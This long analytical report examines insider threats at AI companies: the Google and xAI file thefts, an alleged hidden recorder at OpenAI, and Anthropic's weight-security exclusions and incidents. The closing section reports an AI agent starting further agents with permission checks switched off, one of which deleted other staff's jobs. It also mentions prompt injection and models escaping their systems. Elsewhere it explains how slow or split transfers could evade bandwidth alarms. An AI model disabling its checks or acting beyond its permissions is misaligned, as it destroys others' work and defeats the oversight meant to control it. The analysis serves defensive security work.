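| Entry records | Existed, but the intern's scans made them false | No role in the case | Acting on mismatches between badge and laptop |
| Exit procedures | A signed statement, and access that continued after he resigned | A signed certificate | Searching a leaver's past transfers at once |

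Blocking transfers to personal storage would probably have been the most effective safeguard, because it doesn't depend on recognising what a file contains. It would have been harder to implement at Google, where the personal account was on the company's own Drive service, so the software would have had to tell personal accounts from work ones. An employee could still photograph a screen, but photographing 14,000 pages is slow and conspicuous.

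The easiest improvement would have been to search further back in employees' transfer records. Google already had the records of Ding's earlier uploads when Fuller questioned him, but found them three weeks later, once it had a reason to search. xAI could have searched Li's transfers on the day he resigned, when he still had four days left at the company. Neither search would have prevented the copying, but both companies would have known about it before they accepted a signed promise. Because a dishonest employee can also sign such a promise, it is mainly useful as evidence in court.

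Better vetting at hiring would not have caught Ding, because he began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020, more than a year after he joined. RAND's six-monthly screening at SL3 might have missed him too, since it covers only people with access to model weights and Ding worked on chips and data-centre software. The judge's findings suggest that Ding was advancing his own career rather than working for a government, so a programme aimed only at spies could have missed him.

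Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". His criticism partly reflects hindsight, since an unusual upload is much easier to spot once the culprit is known. But Google didn't need hindsight to catch the badge mismatch, because it had built a check for that exact trick, and the check failed when an employee used the trick.

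### What prosecution can and cannot do

Ding lost his job, his freedom for up to a year and possibly his right to live in the United States, which will worry other engineers with something to lose. The sentence itself may not deter someone who hopes to found a valuable company. Another engineer, who transferred more than 3,600 files, including missile-detection technology, received a much longer sentence of 46 months after pleading guilty to one count, according to the US Department of Justice. Ding also went undetected for 19 months, and people who don't expect to be caught have little reason to consider the sentence.

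The US government can also penalise companies that its courts may never try. On 19 October 2026 it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The restrictions make it harder for the five to raise money but do not return anything to Google.

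Investigators can seize laptops and close accounts, and in Ding's case they may have acted before he shared or used what he took. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. But courts cannot take back what an engineer remembers. When Rongshu's chairman asked in 2022 whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not after they left the job.

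A company may be unable to prove that a rival used its stolen method. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to a model's abilities without deep access to the rival's systems and development history. A company usually gets that access only after persuading a judge that its case is strong enough to continue, which xAI never did against OpenAI.

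Court cases are also a poor guide to how common such thefts are, because they include only thefts that someone noticed and reported. They probably over-represent clumsy thieves. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google still learned of it only because Ding advertised his plans on a stage in Beijing, so a thief who kept quiet might never have been prosecuted.

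## The recording device at OpenAI and the warnings before it

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in one of the company's San Francisco conference rooms. Federal prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at OpenAI, with putting it there. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

The Google and xAI cases involved copied files, which a company may be able to trace in its transfer records. A conversation in a meeting room leaves no such record, so Google's network monitoring software would not have helped. Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery did not surprise them. Staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders about security since before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022.

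### The sequence of events

The dates up to the arrest come from an FBI complaint and affidavit, which prosecutors summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives further details from the affidavit. The claims about Alfozan's conduct in these documents are allegations.

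| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Alfozan joins OpenAI |
| About mid-August 2026 | He allegedly asks an internal AI tool about meeting rooms |
| September | Cameras record him near the executive conference room on ten days |
| About 28 September | Someone, allegedly Alfozan, installs the recorder |
| 30 September | Staff find it |
| 5 October | Alfozan allegedly enters the room and looks behind the television; security staff find a second device in his bag |
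| 9 October | FBI agents arrest him |
| 13 October | The complaint becomes public, and he first appears in court |
| 19 October | A judge orders him held until trial |
| November | He pleads not guilty |
| 24 November | The same judge allows his release on a $1 million bond |
| 25 November | Prosecutors ask the court to revoke the release |
| 3 December | Date of the hearing on that request |
| January 2027 | Date set for the trial |

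Some later coverage, including a photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, gives 5 October as the date the device was planted. According to the complaint, OpenAI had already found the first recorder by then, and footage from that day shows Alfozan checking the place where it had been.

Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room. They used it for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials and business partners, and often discussed unpublished research, product plans and strategy there. A recorder in that room could have picked up OpenAI's dealings with governments and the kind of know-how that RAND's experts thought was short enough to leak in a single conversation.

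The recorder was a commercially made circuit board about the size of a thumb, with a microphone and a memory card. It was wrapped in toilet paper. According to the affidavit, between 24 and 30 September someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to make a series of requests for help building such a device. Investigators connect the account to Alfozan through shared identifiers and network addresses. The complaint does not charge his wife.

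OpenAI described the recorder as sophisticated, with advanced encryption and a design meant to evade detection, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). The company also said it had evidence that Alfozan planned to place more devices elsewhere in the office. OpenAI's description may be fair, but the parts were ordinary. If the affidavit is right, one engineer with a chatbot could make the device in about a week, without a laboratory or help from an intelligence service.

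Nobody has publicly established whether the first recorder captured a conversation. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files. The company and the Justice Department have said the contents were encrypted, but the FBI agent wrote that they "may have been" encrypted.

On 5 October, security staff found a second recording board of the same make in a bag that, prosecutors say, Alfozan had left in a printer room. The bag also held his wallet and identity card. Staff removed the board. Alfozan reported the bag lost, collected it the next day and then complained in writing that someone had stolen cash, headphones and other items. The board is stronger evidence than his presence in a corridor because it links him to the same kind of equipment, but it does not show who plugged in the first recorder.

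### The charge and the dispute over bail

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with a single offence under the federal Wiretap Act, punishable by up to five years in prison. The charge covers "endeavoring to use" a device as well as using one, so the lack of a recovered recording may not matter much. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government. But the director of the FBI and the director of national intelligence both presented the arrest, when they announced it, as a matter of protecting American AI from foreign rivals.

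The foreign connection came up mainly in the argument over bail. According to ABC News, prosecutors said Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He held a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after his arrest. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official then paid for his wife and infant son to leave sooner. Saudi Arabia has no extradition treaty with the United States.

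His lawyers said he had bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before a device was allegedly installed, and that he planned to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia before returning to his home and career in California. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020, and had a citizenship interview in November.

The date of the purchase makes it unlikely that Alfozan booked the flight because OpenAI had found the recorder. It is weaker evidence against a plan, since he allegedly began asking about meeting rooms in about mid-August. A job offer from a foreign royal is not a crime, and as of mid-October prosecutors had not said what they thought Alfozan meant to do with any recordings.

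On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. Tse was troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to cover all of Alfozan's bail. The judge asked whether the offer would stand at $10 million and compared it to a blank cheque, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

Five weeks later Tse reversed the decision. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said. Alfozan had to put up $500,000, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026) reported that he must wear an ankle monitor and await trial at his home in Millbrae, south of San Francisco.

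The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that the request assumed, without support, that their investigation was over. Both arguments appear in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises CNBC's court reporting.

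Prosecutors have since made broader allegations. They claim that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, investigators also found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, dating up to September 2026. At least one allegedly involved representatives of a foreign government, and many may contain trade secrets. Alfozan had allegedly sorted AI-written transcripts of some recordings by date and content.

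If prosecutors can prove this, it would be far more serious than one recorder that may have captured nothing. To show theft of trade secrets, they would still need to prove what the recordings contain and what the person who made them intended. The failure of the economic espionage counts against Ding in the Google case shows that contact with a foreign government does not prove a plan to benefit it. Alfozan's lawyer says he is complying with all the conditions of his release and is not a flight risk.

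### Who could walk into the room

Alfozan had no authority to enter the executive conference room or join the meetings there, according to the complaint. The rule about reservations evidently did not keep him out, since a calendar can block an engineer's booking but not physical entry. If the door had no lock, or opened to any employee's badge, the rule depended on people obeying it and on others noticing violations.

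Offices are harder to guard than data centres because more people have a reason to be there. Guards can question anyone they do not recognise in a server hall, but conference rooms are regularly used by employees and visited by assistants, cleaners, caterers and technicians who repair the screens. An engineer who enters an empty conference room may just want a quiet place to make a call. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had already installed turnstiles and enclosed spaces for secret work, but turnstiles let through anyone with an employee's badge.

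A badge reader on the door that admitted only people allowed to reserve the room would have been a cheap improvement. It would have kept an unauthorised engineer out or recorded the entry, but it would not have stopped someone from following an executive's assistant inside or asking a cleaner to open the door. Blocking unused sockets on televisions and other equipment would also help, because a hidden recorder with no outside power lasts only as long as its battery.

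Soundproofing, which RAND's experts debated at length, would not have helped here because it protects only against listeners outside the walls. RAND added surveillance from inside a building to its list of attacks in July 2026, about ten weeks before OpenAI found the recorder.

### What the cameras and searches contributed

Corridor cameras showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. They showed him in the area from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. on 28 September, the day someone compiled the recorder's software. OpenAI had no camera inside the room at the time, so the footage from that day does not show who went behind the television.

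None of this appears to have raised an alarm as it happened, which is unsurprising because an employee in a corridor looks like any other and guards can't watch every corridor. The footage became useful only once investigators had a date and a room to look for, much like Google's records of Ding's uploads.

By 5 October, the room had a camera and OpenAI was working with the FBI. Prosecutors say the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television that afternoon. His entry that day is poor evidence of a failure to secure the room after the discovery, because investigators may have left it accessible to see who came back. That would have been a sensible way to identify a suspect they could not see in earlier footage.

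The Justice Department and Gioino both say that OpenAI staff found the recorder, but neither explains whether they were conducting a planned search. The difference matters because a team that checks behind every television on a schedule will find other devices too, whereas a technician who went to fix a cable may have found this one by luck.

At SL3, RAND recommends searching for hidden devices about once a month. If someone installs a recorder at a random point between searches, the next search will find it two weeks later on average, with about a one in fifteen chance of finding it within two days. OpenAI found the device in about two days, so it either searches its executive rooms much more often than RAND suggests, had a warning, or was lucky.

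Radio detectors can find devices that transmit, but they may miss a recorder that only stores sound. Security teams therefore also have to search by hand, including behind furniture, in every room where people discuss secrets. A company that holds sensitive conversations in dozens of ordinary meeting rooms cannot search them all every day. Confining those conversations to a few locked rooms would make frequent searches practical, but staff would have to stop discussing the same subjects at their desks.

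### The internal AI tool

Before anyone built a recorder, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI assistant meant for OpenAI employees where important meetings took place. He asked about building addresses, meeting rooms, and the rooms' capacities and calendars, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Gioino reports that he asked which rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. A court filing also alleges that he used the tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

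Most of these questions could have innocent explanations. Anyone organising a meeting needs to know how many people a room holds, and an employee considering a job in Saudi Arabia might be curious about his employer's plans there. The prosecution's case depends on considering the questions together and alongside the recorder.

Without the AI tool, an employee would have had to search calendars and internal pages one at a time, or ask the assistants who arrange executives' meetings, who might have wondered why an engineer wanted to know. The tool made both steps unnecessary, but it left a written record of each question, which is better evidence than anyone's memory of a conversation.

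That record seems to have helped investigators after the event, but there is no public sign that it helped anyone beforehand. Fortune asked OpenAI whether Alfozan's questions had triggered an alert before staff found the device, and had received no reply when it published. An alert would have been hard to design. If 5,000 employees each asked ten questions a day, a filter that wrongly flagged one question in a thousand would produce 50 false alarms daily. Someone would have to investigate each one, and some of the employees investigated would reasonably resent it.

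Limiting what the tool can retrieve is more promising. Under the principle of least privilege, an assistant should search only the documents that the person asking is allowed to open. This helps only if those permissions are strict. If every employee can read the executives' calendars, an assistant that follows these permissions will still summarise the calendars for any employee who asks. The company has to reconsider who needs each document, because a person can now combine thousands of them with one question.

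DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers think AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. The alleged use of the assistant supports this view, because tighter document permissions would have made it harder to choose where to put a microphone, even though they would not have prevented someone from planting one.

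### Whether vetting would have helped

Alfozan studied at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, and prosecutors say he had worked in technology in the Bay Area for a decade. Nothing in the public record suggests that a background check in 2025 would have given OpenAI a reason to reject him. Most of the signs prosecutors now cite, chiefly the messages about a job in Saudi Arabia, concern his time at the company.

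RAND's ISL4 rules on personal relationships and foreign travel might have prompted a conversation about the royal's offers. But the rules depend on employees answering honestly, and Ding did not tell Google about the companies he was working for. They also intrude heavily on the lives of employees with relatives abroad, most of whom will never steal anything. Restricting access to the room would have protected it from a dishonest employee of any nationality, without anyone having to judge Alfozan's loyalties.

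### Years of warnings from staff

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees had earlier taken security concerns to senior leaders and the board of directors (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). The employees argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily learn sensitive details of OpenAI's technology.

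One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, or monorepo, where anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. Software companies often organise code this way so that engineers can find and reuse each other's work and change a shared component everywhere at once, but one bribed engineer or stolen password can then expose all of it.

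The monorepo was also dense and confusing, which may once have deterred a thief who did not know where to look. AI agents, the kind of product these companies sell, can now read through that much material quickly, so a company can no longer rely on the bulk of its information to protect its secrets. The internal assistant allegedly made information about meeting rooms and calendars easier to find in the same way.

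OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and Slack, a workplace chat system. Some employees also feared that a determined intruder could find crucial information there. In RAND's example, Dr Chen gets the secret recipe from a similar chat channel.

Some of the employees who raised concerns concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense. Reuters noted that extra security could slow development and possibly complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public. A serious theft could do the same, but it might never happen or be discovered, while waiting for permission to read code delays a team every day.

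The report is limited as evidence because its five sources are a small part of a large company, and most remain anonymous. Former employees may also remember warnings that events seemed to confirm better than those that came to nothing. However, their complaints are specific, and OpenAI mainly disputes how much the open access exposed, rather than whether it existed.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate code stores with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not hold all of its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. The company also said it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five sources agreed.

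Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and therefore invested heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and states. Widmann called protecting its technology, data and people a responsibility the company takes seriously and "a matter of national importance". Widmann also said OpenAI's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job" by identifying risks and responding decisively, and that the company would keep strengthening its defences as technology and threats changed.

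Much of the reply is compatible with what the former employees said. Most of a company's code can be in one place while its most valuable secrets are elsewhere. Staff accounts of 2022 or 2024 may also have been accurate then but outdated by late 2026. If the weights are outside the monorepo, a thief with access to the code still could not run OpenAI's models, but could learn methods that might improve a rival's. It is unclear from the reply how much of that know-how the shared code reveals, and to how many people.

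### The engineers moved to security in August

Two of Reuters' sources said OpenAI has begun to change course. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, recently took charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems. One source said Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure.

Reassigning that many engineers takes them away from building and maintaining products, so it is some evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up speed for security. But the figure comes from a single person, and it doesn't show how long the engineers will stay or what they have finished. Together with the hiring of counterintelligence staff, the reassignment shows that OpenAI was already spending more on security before anyone found the recorder. Production engineers can narrow access to code and make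 logs more useful, but other people would have to handle locks and searches in the executive offices.

### The break-ins of 2023 and July 2026

In July 2026, the month before the reassignment, the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI through employees' accounts. An intruder who controls an employee's account can open whatever that employee can, so the staff's complaint about broad access to code applies to outside attackers as well as to colleagues.

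The New York Times reported in July 2024 on an earlier intrusion, in which a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology. The intrusion happened early in 2023, and the hacker did not reach the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data had been stolen.

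OpenAI brought in the FBI within days of finding the recorder, so its handling of such incidents had changed since the 2023 intrusion. The public learned of that intrusion more than a year later, and only because people told a newspaper, so outsiders should hesitate to judge which company is safest by counting incidents at each.

### Whether the programme worked

OpenAI can make a good case for its response. It found the first recorder about two days after it was allegedly installed, copied the memory card, put a camera in the room, found a second device and helped the FBI make an arrest three days before the suspect's flight. By comparison, Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads, needed a tip from an outsider to do so, and let him back into the office afterwards.

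OpenAI did poorly at prevention. According to prosecutors, an engineer with no reason to be in the room got behind the television unnoticed, after spending weeks near it and asking the company's own software where important people met. Better rules on access to rooms and documents could have interrupted that plan at several points before the recorder was in place.

How well OpenAI detects such devices is still uncertain, and the answer depends largely on the recordings that prosecutors described in November. If they show that Alfozan secretly recorded dozens of meetings over a longer period, OpenAI missed a great deal of recording before it found one device. If the court rejects that claim and a planned search found the recorder, Widmann would be largely right that the programme did its job in detecting it. Either way, one discovery cannot show how reliable the searches are, because nobody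 knows how many devices they have missed.

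## How Anthropic judges its own security

Anthropic publishes long assessments of its own risks every few months. They describe its main protections for model weights, the attackers it does not expect to stop, and some embarrassing failures, though Anthropic decides what to leave out. By contrast, most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's security comes from prosecutors, former employees and the company's replies to them.

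### The attackers that ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic sets its safeguards through its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy calls for stronger protections as models become more dangerous, grouped into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 is the baseline. ASL-3 is for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. It combines limits on what users can get out of a model with security against theft of the weights.

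Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In its report on that decision, Anthropic described measures to protect the weights against non-state attackers and admitted that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3. RAND expects a company at SL3 to withstand insiders, but Anthropic makes no such claim about the insiders closest to the weights.

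An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, sets out the exclusions. Anthropic aims for strong protection against most attackers, but not against:

- state programmes that specifically target the company, for example by recruiting its staff or inventing new attacks
- about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, which can find and use software flaws unknown to the vendor
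- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights

Anthropic uses "sophisticated" in an unusual sense, to mean anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The term depends on permissions rather than skill, so it includes a careless junior engineer who can ask for an hour's access but not a talented hacker in the sales department. ASL-3 would not cover the bribed engineer who could copy weights at RAND's lower levels.

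Despite the exclusion, Anthropic's controls would hinder an employee who attempted theft, but the company does not claim that they would be enough to prevent it. The size of this gap depends on how many employees can request access, a number the appendix does not include.

### The change to the insider rule in May 2025

Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders the ASL-3 security standard excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.2 of the policy widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, a change Anthropic described as a minor revision to a footnote.

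The change was substantial for insider threats. Anthropic previously had to protect the weights from an employee who wanted to sell them to a competitor, even if that employee worked with the weights every day. The new wording removed that requirement.

The timing is also hard to defend. Anthropic relaxed the requirement eight days before announcing that it was applying the standard, so it is reasonable to suspect that it could not have met the old version. There is a good argument for the new wording, since few companies could honestly promise to stop a trusted engineer, and keeping a narrow promise is better than breaking a broad one. But Anthropic could have kept the requirement and admitted falling short of it.

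The same problem has come up with other parts of the policy. By August 2026 Anthropic had rewritten its thresholds for novel biological weapons and for AI that automates AI research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) argued that companies should honour thresholds even when they think a particular case "should not count", because that is the purpose of committing in advance. thezvi accepted that companies must sometimes be able to relax a rule, or they would never adopt strict ones, but thought the bar for doing so should be much higher when a company is about to cross the threshold.

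### The present policy

Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It kept the ASL labels but dropped the lists of controls required at each level, which it had found too rigid. It now publishes risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals instead. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic explained when it rewrote the policy that some safeguards it had once imagined for later models, such as preventing misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. The policy therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation, as thezvi summarises it, is that theft of model weights should not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe even if malicious insiders have high levels of access, although Anthropic's own standard does not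 cover such insiders.

The argument that one company cannot manage security alone is convincing for attacks by the most capable states, and RAND also thought companies would need government help to resist them. The argument is weaker for insider threats, since RAND thought a company could put most of the urgent measures it recommended in place within about a year.

### Ten controls, six with hidden caveats

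The February appendix on weight security lists ten "notable" controls. Anthropic says they are part of a programme that covers attacks on staff devices, suppliers, buildings and cloud systems, as well as attempts to gain wider permissions and move data out. The last column below gives an assessment of how much each control would hinder an employee who already has access to the weights.

| Control | Purpose | Effect on an employee with access |
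|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Make a large copy slow | Slows the copy |
| Approval by a second employee | Stop one person opening the weights alone | Strong, unless the colleague colludes or approves out of habit |
| Only approved software on staff devices | Block malware | Makes copying tools harder to run |
| Hardware security keys | Defeat false login pages | Little, because the employee has a key |
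| Only approved devices | Keep other computers out | Little, because the employee has an approved laptop |
| Limits on cloud storage locations | Keep weights inside the company's perimeter | Strong against copying to a personal account |
| Hourly login for privileged accounts | Limit the use of stolen passwords | Little |
| Separate network segments | Stop an intruder moving between systems | Little, if the employee works in the right segment |
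| Central monitoring | Detect unusual activity | Useful if someone responds |
| Rejection of commands from unapproved locations | Make stolen credentials useless elsewhere | Little, if the employee is at work |

Five of the ten protections mainly stop outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials. They are sensible because outsiders often get in that way, but they do little to protect against employees themselves.

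The list in the February appendix does not include guards, door locks, searches for hidden devices or staff screening. Anthropic may well have all of them, since it lists only some of its controls. In October 2024 it published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included a structured insider-threat programme, regular sweeps for listening devices, searches for intruders, and tests in which a red team tries to get into the buildings. The plans also included decoy model weights that would set off an alarm if opened. The appendix does not show which of these plans Anthropic carried out.

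Anthropic also redacted parts of the report for public safety, including an entire appendix and a footnote about the need for a second employee's approval. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the weight-security appendix in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has the same ten controls, and Anthropic has redacted caveats to six of them without identifying which.

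There is good reason to hide the caveats, since a thief could use a list of exceptions to decide where to start. But hiding them also makes the public version much less informative. A rule that a second employee must approve access would look the same in public whether it exempted three emergency administrators or half the research staff.

In the August report, Anthropic again left sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that can chain together new flaws. It said that no frontier developer can currently withstand such attackers, and that it expects the problem to get harder for three reasons. New computing sites add places to attack, and some of the companies that run them have weaker security than others. AI is strengthening attackers faster than defences are improving. And as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or copy its models through normal access, stealing the weights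 becomes more attractive by comparison.

This matters more now that Anthropic keeps its strongest models internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release a model it calls Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than its top Mythos models. A thief who took it would have a model that no customer can buy. thezvi thought the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and called it "no good" that Anthropic still protects its weights only to ASL-3.

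### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The effect of the first control on Anthropic's list depends on connection speed. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so sending it takes about 9.3 days at 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second, or about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (one billion bits) a second. These speeds are illustrative, because the appendix does not give Anthropic's limits.

| Size of the copy | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
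|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Compressed to a quarter | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| Compressed to a tenth | 13 minutes | 22 hours |

Limiting the speed of outbound connections helps protect model weights because they are so large. Staff can still send emails, code and documents without much trouble, but a thief would need days to send out a full copy of a model.

A limit on how fast data can leave, on its own, only gives defenders time to notice a theft. If nobody intervenes, the thief still gets the whole model, because a connection of 10 megabits per second can carry about 39 terabytes in a year. At that speed, a thief could send a terabyte in about 9 days, little more than half of the 17 days that xAI says it took to discover Li's copying. RAND's SL4 avoids this problem by also capping the total amount of data that can leave.

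With good monitoring, the slower connection greatly reduces how much a thief can take. Suppose an alarm goes off and someone cuts the connection one hour after the theft begins. At 10 megabits a second, the thief has 4.5 gigabytes, less than half a per cent of the model. At 1 gigabit a second, the thief has 450 gigabytes, nearly half of it. The company therefore needs someone on duty at night and at weekends with the authority to cut off traffic without waiting for a manager.

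A thief could try to avoid the alarm by sending data at a rate well below the limit. At 1 megabit a second, the copy would take about three months but would be easier to mistake for ordinary traffic. A thief could also divide the file among ten machines if the limit applied to each machine separately. So the monitoring has to add up the data leaving through every route over weeks, as well as look for sudden bursts. Network monitoring would not detect someone carrying the weights out on a drive.

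### The hardening drive of April 2026

According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences in early April 2026, and gave it priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its Mythos models were valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using large numbers of AI agents, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly.

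Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that an account holds all the time, so a thief who takes over the account can use it immediately. With temporary access, the thief would have to request access first, and a colleague might refuse the request or remember it later.

Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This is stronger than limiting transfer speeds, because a thief needs an approved destination before sending anything. The company says it also made internal services verify each other's identity, retired old systems, strengthened the isolated environments where its programs run, and improved its monitoring of its machines.

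For this effort, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. This is better evidence of commitment than a written promise, because a company in a close race does not give up that much product work for appearances.

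It is weaker evidence of results, because Anthropic did not publish how many accounts had standing access before and after the cuts, or how many of the 150 engineers worked on security in particular. Anthropic had already planned in October 2024 to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights, and a year and a half later it was still reducing that access. The cuts also do not increase the number of insiders ASL-3 is meant to protect against, because anyone who can request temporary access still counts as sophisticated and is therefore excluded.

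### Contractors with a key to Mythos Preview

Also in April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had been using models without permission. The contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release.

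The key worked for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of those weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The model ran without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The company says nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

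Anthropic took ninety minutes to respond, which is fast, but that doesn't include the time before an outside tip alerted it. It could at least cancel the key, which it could not have done with a stolen copy of the weights.

A much larger problem on the same contractor platforms lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting intended for internal use switched off the biological filters for everyone giving feedback there. During that time, about 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting also switched off the record of what the filters would have caught, so nobody saw the warnings that might have revealed the mistake.

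Anthropic relied on the labelling firms to vet their workers, and many had no screening that could stop even a poorly resourced attacker. In a footnote, the company admitted that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of them. It later had a Claude model search the conversations for misuse. After excluding transcripts from Anthropic's own teams and deliberate safety tests, staff read the remaining 62 that the model had flagged and found no clearly concerning misuse.

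If a company vets its own engineers carefully but lets dozens of outside firms choose who can talk to an unfiltered model, it has put its effort in the wrong place, at least for the risk from that access. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February report. In August it corrected the February rating for the risk from known kinds of biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low", and said it now thought similar problems elsewhere were more likely.

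### Why Anthropic counts its own AI agents as a risk

Many of Anthropic's AI agents now have the kind of access that makes an employee an insider. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files and running commands. Claude writes a large majority of the code in the company's products, according to The Next Web, and staff also use it in model training and security work. In its August post, Anthropic listed two new dangers alongside the theft of weights: its own models might escape its systems, and attackers might use AI models, including Anthropic's, to break in.

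Agents can go wrong in much the same ways as people. An agent may misunderstand an instruction and delete something important. An outsider may take control of an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Or training may have given the model a tendency to pursue its task in ways its developer would forbid.

The August risk report contains an example of the careless kind. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted many jobs belonging to other people, and staff discovered the agents only because those jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record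 that could confirm this.

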